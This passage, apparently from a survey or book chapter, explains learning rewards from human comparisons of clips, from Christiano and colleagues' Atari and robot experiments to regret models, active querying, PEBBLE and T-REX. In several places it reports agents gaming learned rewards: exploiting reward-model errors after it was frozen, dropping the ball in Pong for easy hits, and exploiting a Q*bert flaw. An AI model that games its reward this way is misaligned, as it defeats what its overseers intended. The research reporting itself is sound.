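A single comparison doesn't show which of the 25 steps in an Atari clip made it better. But over many comparisons, steps with the ball behind the opponent's paddle appear repeatedly in the preferred clips, while ordinary rallying appears in both preferred and rejected clips. The reward model therefore fits the human judgements best by giving high rewards to steps where the ball is behind the opponent's paddle.

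### What comparisons leave open

If the reward model added 5 to its prediction for every step, both 25-step clips would gain 125 points, and the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to the other would stay the same. Comparisons therefore can't determine whether a typical step is worth +5 or −5. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also rescaled them to a fixed spread so that the learning algorithm received numbers of a consistent size.

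The choice of zero point would matter if the agent could end a run early. It would gain by prolonging the run if every step had a positive reward, and by ending it quickly if every step had a negative one. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by removing all early endings. A robot that fell over stayed in the simulation, and an Atari agent got no signal that a game had ended. Removing early endings resembles Knox and Stone's remedy for circling.

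Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for the change. If a run stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task without human feedback. For the same reason, they blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also removed the usual penalty for large motor forces from the robot tasks, because labellers can't see forces in a video.

### Which clips to ask about

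A neural network can fit a few hundred comparisons in many ways, some of them wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. The agent's reward was the average of the three models' normalised predictions. To keep the models from memorising the answers, the researchers held out about 37 percent of the data for each one and penalised large network weights. They adjusted the penalty to keep each model's loss on the held-out data only slightly above its training loss.

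The ensemble also helped to choose which pairs of clips to show the labeller. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the labeller's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the labeller will prefer clip 1 in one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the system would keep the first, because at least two of the models must be substantially wrong about it and the labeller's answer will help to correct them.

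The timing of the comparisons also mattered. On the robot tasks, a quarter of them used clips from an untrained policy acting at random, which gave the agent a rough reward to start from. The system then requested comparisons at a gradually decreasing rate, which had halved after 2 million timesteps. The later comparisons covered situations that the agent reached only after it had improved.

### Robots and Atari games

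Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. They compared three ways of training:

- ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward;
- the new method with human labellers, mostly contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked;
- the new method with a program as the judge, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

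The eight simulated robot tasks included balancing a pendulum, running and swimming. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as effective as those a program made from the true reward to equally effective. But on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, people did better than the program. They had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

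With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the program's answers contained only a coarse version of that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but eventually got near that level. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never reached it. With 5,500 human comparisons, most agents did about as well as, or slightly worse than, they did with the same number from the program. Often, agents did about as well with human comparisons as with 40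 percent fewer from the program. Possible reasons include mistakes, disagreements between contractors on the same run, and bursts of labelling that covered some stretches of training much better than others.

The agents trained by people and by the program differed most on two games. One was Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a stack of blocks to change their colours. The agent trained on human comparisons never cleared the first level, while the agent trained by the program eventually did well. The program could look up the points scored in each clip, but people had to work out what was happening from less than two seconds of play. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people found the clips too confusing.

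In Enduro, a driving game, the agent learned better from human labellers than from comparisons based on the game's score. The player has to overtake other cars, which an untrained agent hardly ever manages, so neither the score nor comparisons based on it give the agent much to learn from. The human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent got useful feedback long before it overtook anyone. This was a form of reward shaping that nobody had to design. The agent beat the same type of algorithm trained on the real score, and roughly equalled DQN, another standard algorithm.

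These comparisons between people and the program are uncertain because each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs. Training on learned rewards was also less stable than ordinary training, so luck may partly explain the success on Ant or the failure on Q\*bert. On two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The general finding that agents can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons is better supported, because it held on most of the fifteen tasks.

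### A backflip in under an hour

The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues tried three of these:

- Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It landed upright each time and then flipped again.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
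- An Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It kept this up for much of the time but got confused when the background changed.

A reward for a backflip seems hard to write. A bonus for rotation might produce a robot that rolls along the ground, and a bonus for height might produce one that just jumps. A labeller, however, only has to recognise which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

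These behaviours have no score, so the evidence is a set of videos. The researchers did all the labelling themselves. They knew how the algorithm worked and what they wanted to see, so their success with the backflip doesn't show that a newcomer could have taught it as quickly.

### Endless rallies, and other tests of the design

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. They used the program as the judge throughout, so human error cannot explain any of the failures.

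Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training caused the most striking failure. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

A reward model trained only on early clips learns only part of the goal. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so its clips give plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little evidence that scoring is good. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover, such as long rallies against an opponent it could beat, and the reward model has no good basis for rating them. If the judge keeps comparing new clips, they will prefer a clip with a winning shot to one with an uneventful rally, and the reward model can learn the difference. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need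 to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

Another test on the robot tasks used single frames instead of clips. The agents did much worse, and would have needed far more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips gave the reward model more information than shorter ones, but less per frame. Very short clips didn't save people much time, because it took them a while to work out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time per judgement grew in proportion to the clip's length, and Christiano and colleagues chose a length at about the point where this began.

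The researchers also tried training the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a number carries more information than a choice between two clips. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made the totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. On the Atari games, where the researchers had already cut the rewards down to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. The main argument for comparisons, though, was that people found it much easier to be consistent when choosing between clips than when giving scores.

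Choosing pairs by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be, as *APRIL* had tried to do on small problems.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the five hours of labelling for an Atari game cost around $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run took about a day on a rented machine and cost around $25.

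They took this as a sign that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the number would have saved $18 per run but left the $25 for computing. But the estimate assumes judges earn the minimum wage, which is enough only if almost anyone can judge the task after reading a page of instructions and playing for five minutes. A specialist paid $100 an hour would cost $500 for the same five hours, and saving comparisons would then matter much more than saving computation.

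## How much of a reward function can comparisons reveal?

More comparisons usually make a reward model more accurate, but no number of them can fully determine a reward function. Some of the remaining ambiguities are harmless because all the reward functions that fit the comparisons lead to the same behaviour. Others leave open whether the agent should take a gamble, or even whether it should finish its task.

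### Three clips and their scores

Suppose people compare three clips of the table-cleaning robot. In clip A it cleans the whole table, in clip B it cleans half, and in clip C it stands still. A reward model gives the clips total scores of 2, 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent, and A over C 88 percent.

Adding 10 to every score leaves all three predictions the same, so these comparisons can't reveal the zero point. They can't reveal the scale either. A fuller version of the formula includes a number β for how reliably people pick the better clip:

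P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R_A − R_B)))

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5 give the same predictions as 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1. If people nearly always choose A over B, the difference in reward may be large, or they may just be careful judges. Researchers usually set β to 1, which fixes the scale by convention. The choice of scale rarely matters, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. It does matter if the designer adds a term in fixed units, such as a hand-written penalty for effort.

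Comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of the differences between clips' scores. If people chose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 95 percent of the time, the gap between B and C would be about three times the gap between A and B. This only works because people make mistakes. If they always chose the better clip, any scores in the right order would fit their choices, such as 100, 1 and 0 for A, B and C.

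### Which gaps change the best policy

An agent sometimes needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10 points. If a win is worth 11 points, the gamble gains half a point on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble loses half a point on average. In both cases, a judge who never errs ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the agent can't tell from these rankings whether to gamble.

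If a judge sometimes errs, their choices would eventually reveal whether a win is worth 9 or 11, but only after many comparisons. With β = 1, the judge would wrongly prefer the safe outcome about once in 8,100 comparisons if a win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. A much less reliable judge, with β = 0.1, would choose the win 71 percent of the time if it is worth 9 and 75 percent if it is worth 11. Distinguishing those two rates with 95 percent reliability would take about 1,400 comparisons of the same pair.

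*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what different kinds of comparison leave unknown about a reward function and whether that missing information matters for finding the best policy. It assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

| What people compare | What stays unknown | Enough to find the best policy? |
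|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole runs, with Bradley–Terry errors | Shaping bonuses, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Clips, without errors | The scale, and in some tasks everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |
| Gambles between whole runs, without errors | The scale, shaping bonuses, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach | Yes |

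A shaping bonus here is an amount Φ(s) that the agent gains on entering a situation s and loses on leaving it. Moving from s to s′ earns the original reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The bonuses cancel along any route, so they don't change which policy is best. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, could keep gaining reward by going in circles because it kept the points for each target.

The top row of the table differs from the three-clip example, where the zero point stayed unknown, because Skalse and colleagues allowed comparisons between clips of different lengths. Adding 1 to the reward for every step adds 3 to a three-step clip but only 2 to a two-step clip, which changes the prediction. Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, compared clips of equal length, where the additions cancel.

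In tasks that can end early, an unknown zero point can lead an agent to avoid finishing. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings. Knox and colleagues kept early endings, and in their experiments rewards learned in the usual way led to catastrophic performance. They addressed this by extending clips past the end of the task with steps known to be worth 0, which gives the reward model a fixed reference point.

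Skalse and colleagues also considered changes to the environment after the reward has been learned. If people only saw the robot on dry floors, their comparisons provide no evidence about steps that are possible only on wet ones. Demonstrations can be even less informative, because they depend only on the average reward over each action's possible outcomes. If the new environment changes the chances of those outcomes, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give the action any average reward.

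### Do people judge a clip by its summed reward?

All of this assumes that the choice model is right. In the usual model, people add up the rewards inside each clip and tend to choose the higher total. Knox and colleagues object that this ignores where the clip starts and ends. In their example, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip and escapes a crash with only a scrape in another. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

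They propose that people judge by regret instead. The regret of a step is the value of the situation under the best possible policy, minus the return expected from taking the chosen action and then following that policy. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and the probability of preferring clip 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

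Regret is the negative of the advantage, measured against the best policy. This standard stays fixed while the agent learns, unlike the one in COACH, which measures the advantage against the agent's current policy.

The two models can rank the same clips in opposite orders. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives such an example, in which a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the run. Under the same rules, suppose the van is five moves from its destination, so its best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip 1 it drives two squares the wrong way and collects a coin on each. In clip 2 it drives two squares towards the destination.

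| | Clip 1: wrong way, two coins | Clip 2: right way, no coins |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 | −2 |
| Best return still available at the end | 43 | 47 |
| Regret | 45 − (0 + 43) = 2 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by summed reward | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 12% | 88% |

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a van-driving task on a 10 × 10 grid. They explained the rewards as dollar amounts, let the workers drive the van, and then showed each worker 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

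Regret predicted the choices better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, though. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 percent, and the summed-reward model about 54 percent. When pairs of clips had the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, which is more direct evidence for regret.

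Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the human answers. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with about 90 or fewer. They had even collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, that model did worse than a van driving at random.

Chance didn't affect the results of actions in this task, so the study couldn't show how people treat luck. If a lottery ticket won, someone judging the outcome would approve of buying it, but someone judging the decision would still criticise it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore separate regret from a third model, which counts the actual rewards and the change in prospects, including the effects of luck. The two models are equivalent when chance plays no part, so the 2022 data support both equally.

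The regret model also assumes that the judge has some idea of the best action. *SP3O* (2026) objects to this assumption and proposes an intermediate model, in which people extrapolate from a clip to what would happen next. Knox and colleagues deliberately made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find, and regret still predicted people's judgements better. But it would probably do worse in a game like Q\*bert, where Christiano and colleagues suspected that people had trouble following the clips.

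Another option is to change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues had already moved in this direction by telling labellers to ignore how many lives were left. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three methods:

- **Showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip.** People followed the intended model closely, but this requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept.
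- **Training people to use a particular model.** This also worked well on the task they had trained on. On a new task, people stopped following one of the two models, possibly because applying it was too tiring.
- **Changing the wording of the question.** This had a reliable effect only for some models in some settings.

### When a wrong choice model does little harm

If people judge by regret but researchers assume they judge by summed reward, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the advantage under the best policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects of training an agent on this estimate as if it were reward.

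If the estimate is exact, the agent still learns the best policy. In the van task without coins, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. The highest total the van can get is 0, by always driving towards the destination. The advantage function is the true reward plus a shaping bonus equal to the value of each situation. It is also easier to learn from, because the van finds out at every step whether it has made a mistake. In simulations, agents learned faster from it than from the true reward.

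A constant error in the estimated reward can change how the van behaves. Suppose the reward model adds 1.5 to every step, so that a move towards the destination earns 1.5 and a move away earns −0.5. Driving one square forwards and one square back then earns 1 point, so the van would shuttle back and forth forever, just as the virtual dogs could have circled for praise. If every loop lost points instead, the van would take the quickest way to end the run, even a bad one.

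Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared an agent that added up the learned scores with one that, like TAMER, always took the action with the highest immediate score. The second agent isn't affected by the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, so the mistake was usually harmless in these small tasks. In 73 of those runs, whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which agent did better. When the mistake did matter, it affected whether the agent ever stopped. Extending clips past the end of the task reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

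Treating advantage as reward also causes problems when the environment changes, even though the original reward function would remain correct. If a road closes, the van may first have to drive away from its destination, but the learned function still penalises that move.

Other kinds of mismatch can do more damage. Most of the theory concerns demonstrations, where the learner also has to assume how people choose. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the reward. But under extra assumptions the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, and in the experiments it consistently fell as the model improved. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far people can depart from an assumed model before the inference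 fails. According to Kaufmann and colleagues' summary of the results, a learner can tolerate quite a range of departures if it assumes random errors of the Bradley–Terry kind, but none if it assumes perfect behaviour.

Random errors are a poor description of shortsightedness, however. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward without seeing a larger one further away. A learner that assumes random errors concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. In these simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

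### Other feedback as a choice between options

Comparisons are only one way for people to convey what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, some of which the person never sees listed. The learner has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for. If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

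P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′)

With two clips as the options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Other feedback fits as follows:

| Feedback | Assumed options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have performed | The run they performed |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to follow the push |
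| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on |
| Praise or scolding | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in training |

The row on praise fits the virtual-dog experiment, in which people praised a mediocre step from a dog that had behaved badly before. In the last row, a hand-written reward counts as evidence of what the designer wanted, but this evidence is reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind.

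Because all these choices depend on the same reward, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also select which kind of feedback to collect next. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

A choice from a larger set of options can convey more information. One comparison provides at most 1 bit, whereas a demonstration chosen from a thousand possible routes could provide up to 10. But the person must be able to perform the task, and the learner must guess correctly what else they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper pack with more peanuts will misread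 the choice. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Comparisons avoid this risk because both options are on the screen.

Ranking gets more information from each judgement without hiding the options. Four items have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking provides up to 4.6 bits of information and determines the results of all six pairwise comparisons. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) notes that ranking becomes mentally demanding as the list grows, so researchers often ask only for the best or worst few.

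Ratings show how good an item is, which lets a learner compare items that nobody judged side by side. But people use scales differently, and many avoid the extremes. Written comments and corrected answers take more work to give and interpret, but can show exactly where an answer went wrong. The same survey found that in HelpSteer3, a dataset of judgements of language-model answers, comparisons alone contained most of the information needed to recover people's overall preference, and scores and comments added only a little. That test favours comparisons because its target was itself a preference. According to the survey, comments are more useful for targeted improvements.

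People could also report how strongly they prefer one clip to another. In principle, an accurate answer of "80 percent" would reveal the difference in scores at once, whereas a learner would need many repeated choices to estimate it. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report higher rewards on simulated robot tasks with such a scale than with fixed choices. But their simulated judge computed the strength from the reward of the better clip alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, clips worth 0.90 and 0.89 would get a strength of 0.95, while clips worth 0.20 and 0 would get only 0.60. The benefit may therefore have come from information about how good the clips were, rather than about how much they differed.

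### How many comparisons are enough?

How much comparisons reveal about a reward function depends on how complicated the reward is and which pairs people see. About 180 comparisons were enough for the van task, whose reward had six components. Christiano and colleagues used 700 for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) connects the question to logistic regression, a standard statistical method. If a score is a weighted sum of features, the difference between two scores is the same weighted sum of the differences in features, so fitting the weights to people's choices is logistic regression. In well-behaved cases, the error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of features to comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

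Language models with 7 billion parameters typically represent an answer with 4,096 features, nearly 700 times the number of components in the van's reward. If the rule held exactly, the same accuracy would require nearly 700 times as many comparisons. The real number can be much lower if only a few combinations of features affect people's choices, and higher if the two answers in most pairs are nearly alike.

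Some weights can't be learned from any number of comparisons. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the choices contain no information about how much people value politeness. If people only ever compare answers to the same question, any part of the reward that depends only on the question cancels out. The reward model may then score a poor answer to one question above an excellent answer to another and still predict every comparison correctly.

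## How can a reward be learned from fewer human judgements?

Human judgements get expensive when only a specialist can give them, or when people have to give new ones for every new behaviour. Researchers have tried asking better questions, learning more from each answer, starting from demonstrations, and having an AI model answer instead of a person.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Some comparisons don't improve a reward model, either because it could already have predicted the answer or because the two clips are so alike that the person can only guess.

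Suppose the table-cleaning robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: its owner mainly wants speed, or mainly wants no spills. It can ask about any of four pairs of clips.

| Clip 1 or clip 2? | Speed-loving owner picks clip 1 | Careful owner picks clip 1 | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical wipes | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 bits |
| Fast with a spill, or slow without one | 95% | 5% | 90 points | 0.71 bits |
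| Slightly faster, or slightly steadier | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 0.19 bits |
| Equally fast, with a spill or without one | 50% | 2% | 48 points | 0.26 bits |

The robot's average prediction is 50 percent for each of the first three pairs, but the disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues used correctly rates the identical wipes as useless.

Expected information gain measures how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the hypotheses:

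gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty the owner would have when choosing. For the second pair, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the matter. The two rules rank the last two pairs differently. Disagreement favours the third pair, but the fourth is more informative, because a careful owner almost never picks a spill.

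Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compared information gain with volume removal, an older method for ruling out as many candidate rewards as possible. They proved that volume removal gives its highest rating to a question with two identical clips. In practice, a person might have to say whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In their user study, 15 people taught simulated systems and 12 taught a real robot arm, answering 15 questions from each method in mixed order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two tasks where the researchers checked, they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The information-gain method can also stop by itself once the best remaining question is worth less than the effort of answering it.

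The rewards in that study were weighted sums of chosen features, so the robot could keep track of many candidate weightings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) explains that, for a neural network, the calculation needs a probability distribution over the network's parameters. An ensemble of three networks is a very rough substitute for that distribution.

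That may be one reason why disagreement did worse than random choice on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, though they didn't test the cause. Networks can also disagree about strange clips that the agent rarely produces, and judgements of those clips do little to improve its ordinary behaviour. The benefit of using disagreement also depends on how many comparisons training begins with. On a simulated running task in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), disagreement scored 41.6 points and random choice 34.2 when training began with 50 comparisons, but the advantage was smaller with 25 or 100. Probably 25 comparisons were too few to make the disagreement meaningful, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without special selection.

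Later work has mostly found small benefits from selecting which pairs people judge. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the ensemble because it slowed training and did no better than random choice. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain, and clip length mattered much more.

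### Exploring first and rescoring old experience

The first comparisons in the 2017 method provide little information, because the labeller is choosing between two clips of a robot twitching at random. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the agent explore before anyone judges it. In this phase, the agent's reward for reaching a situation is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th most similar situation in its memory. A robot gets little reward for lying on its back for the hundredth time, because its memory holds many similar situations, and much more for rearing up for the first time. The labeller then compares clips of visibly different behaviours.

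PEBBLE also learns more from each step the agent takes. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which discard their data after each update. Off-policy algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, but each stored step carries the reward the model predicted at the time. Lee and colleagues therefore recalculated the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changed. If an early model gave +0.8 to a hop on one leg and a later one gives −0.3, the agent can learn from the stored hop using the new reward, without hopping again.

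The human labels stay usable as the agent's policy changes because, unlike the stored praise in Deep COACH, a judgement that one clip is better than another doesn't refer to the current policy.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 comparisons, did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, rescoring helped a great deal and exploring first helped further. Choosing uncertain pairs also helped on this robot, but made no difference on the two simpler robots.

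A program made the comparisons in those tests. Lee and colleagues then made 50 comparisons themselves to teach the one-legged Hopper to do backflips. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for the same task. In both cases the researchers were the judges and the evidence is a video, so nobody knows whether the two robots flip equally well. With 200 comparisons, Lee and colleagues also taught a two-legged walker to use both legs, after it had earned the maximum hand-written reward by walking on one.

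*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) went further by training the reward model on other tasks first, so that human judgements were needed only to adapt it to the new one. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched PEBBLE with a twentieth of the comparisons. On three of the tasks, halving that number made almost no difference. The count excludes the data from the earlier tasks, so the saving depends on having related tasks to learn from.

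### Demonstrations plus comparisons

Random exploration rarely gets far in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to find a way through a maze. If no clip shows any progress, a labeller has nothing to reward. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this by starting from recordings of an expert game tester, three to nine episodes per game:

1. The policy learned to copy the expert's actions.
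2. The copy played the game, a labeller compared clips of its play, and a reward model learned from the comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the policy on the learned reward. An extra term in the training kept the expert's actions rated above the alternatives in the recorded situations.
4. The labeller kept comparing new clips as the agent improved.

In some runs, the researchers also created labels without asking people for more judgements. They paired each early clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and recorded the expert's as better, which raised the number of initial comparisons from 500 to 1,500.

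They tested nine games with four budgets, from 6,800 comparisons down to 1,133. In most runs, a program that knew the score did the comparing. Even with the smallest budget, demonstrations plus comparisons beat imitation alone in seven games. The benefit over comparisons alone varied more:

- In Montezuma's Revenge and the detective game Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress on any budget.
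- In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.
- In Enduro, demonstrations did harm, because the expert wasn't very good and the agent kept being pulled back towards the expert's play.

At Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, a person would need nine hours to make the 6,800 comparisons for Q\*bert. Demonstrations cut the human time by about two thirds, to about 84 minutes of recorded play and an hour and a half of comparisons. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time. But an hour of an expert's play may cost more than an hour of a contractor's comparisons.

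Human labellers did about as well as the program in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, and their preferences also differed from the score. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive.

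### A fresh agent and a frozen reward model

In principle, reusing a finished reward model to train new agents could save labels. Ibarz and colleagues tried this by freezing the reward models from their most successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch.

The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though having a fully trained reward from the first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did far worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviours that the reward model mistakenly rated highly.

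The original agents could have found the same loopholes, but when one began to exploit an error, the labeller saw clips of the behaviour and marked them as bad. The next version of the reward model then corrected the error. A new agent takes a different path through the game and finds errors that the old comparisons never covered. Freezing a reward model to avoid collecting more judgements is therefore risky, even when the model has already trained one good agent.

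### Learning from a dozen ranked attempts

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, needed far fewer judgements. Their method, T-REX, starts from a small set of mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A person can rank twelve demonstrations with at most 66 comparisons, one for each pair.

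The ranked demonstrations are too few to train a neural network, so T-REX cuts them into short clips. It pairs a clip from a worse attempt with a clip from a better one and labels the second as preferred. This produced 6,000 training pairs for most games. Many of the labels are wrong, because a good attempt has bad moments, but the errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. The clip from the better attempt always started at the same point in the game as the other clip or later, which encouraged the reward model to give higher rewards as the game progressed.

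The ranking lets the agent surpass its teacher. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning looks for one that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. If a robot falls over after one, two and three metres in three demonstrations, and they are ranked by distance, the learned reward will probably favour moving forward, so an agent that maximises it has a reason to go further than three metres.

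With rankings based on the true score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored nothing. When online workers did the ranking, it still beat the best demonstration in five games, although the workers' majority verdicts were often wrong. But this took at least 396 human judgements, six for each of 66 pairs, and each judgement compared whole games rather than short clips. The demonstrations also came from half-trained agents. With recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

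Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for human rankings. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs that policy with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones, and ranks runs with less of this noise above runs with more. In the Atari tests, the random share rose in five steps from 2 to 100 percent, with 20 runs at each step. Agents trained on the rewards learned from these rankings beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, but did much worse than the demonstrator in Pong.

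The reported results for both methods are the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do less well. D-REX also assumes that more noise always means worse behaviour, which *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) suggests may fail in more complex tasks. Both methods train the agent on a fixed reward, without anyone checking for loopholes. D-REX's score in Q\*bert, over 22,000 against 850 for the best demonstration, came from a known flaw in the game that gives almost unlimited points.

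### Letting an AI model judge

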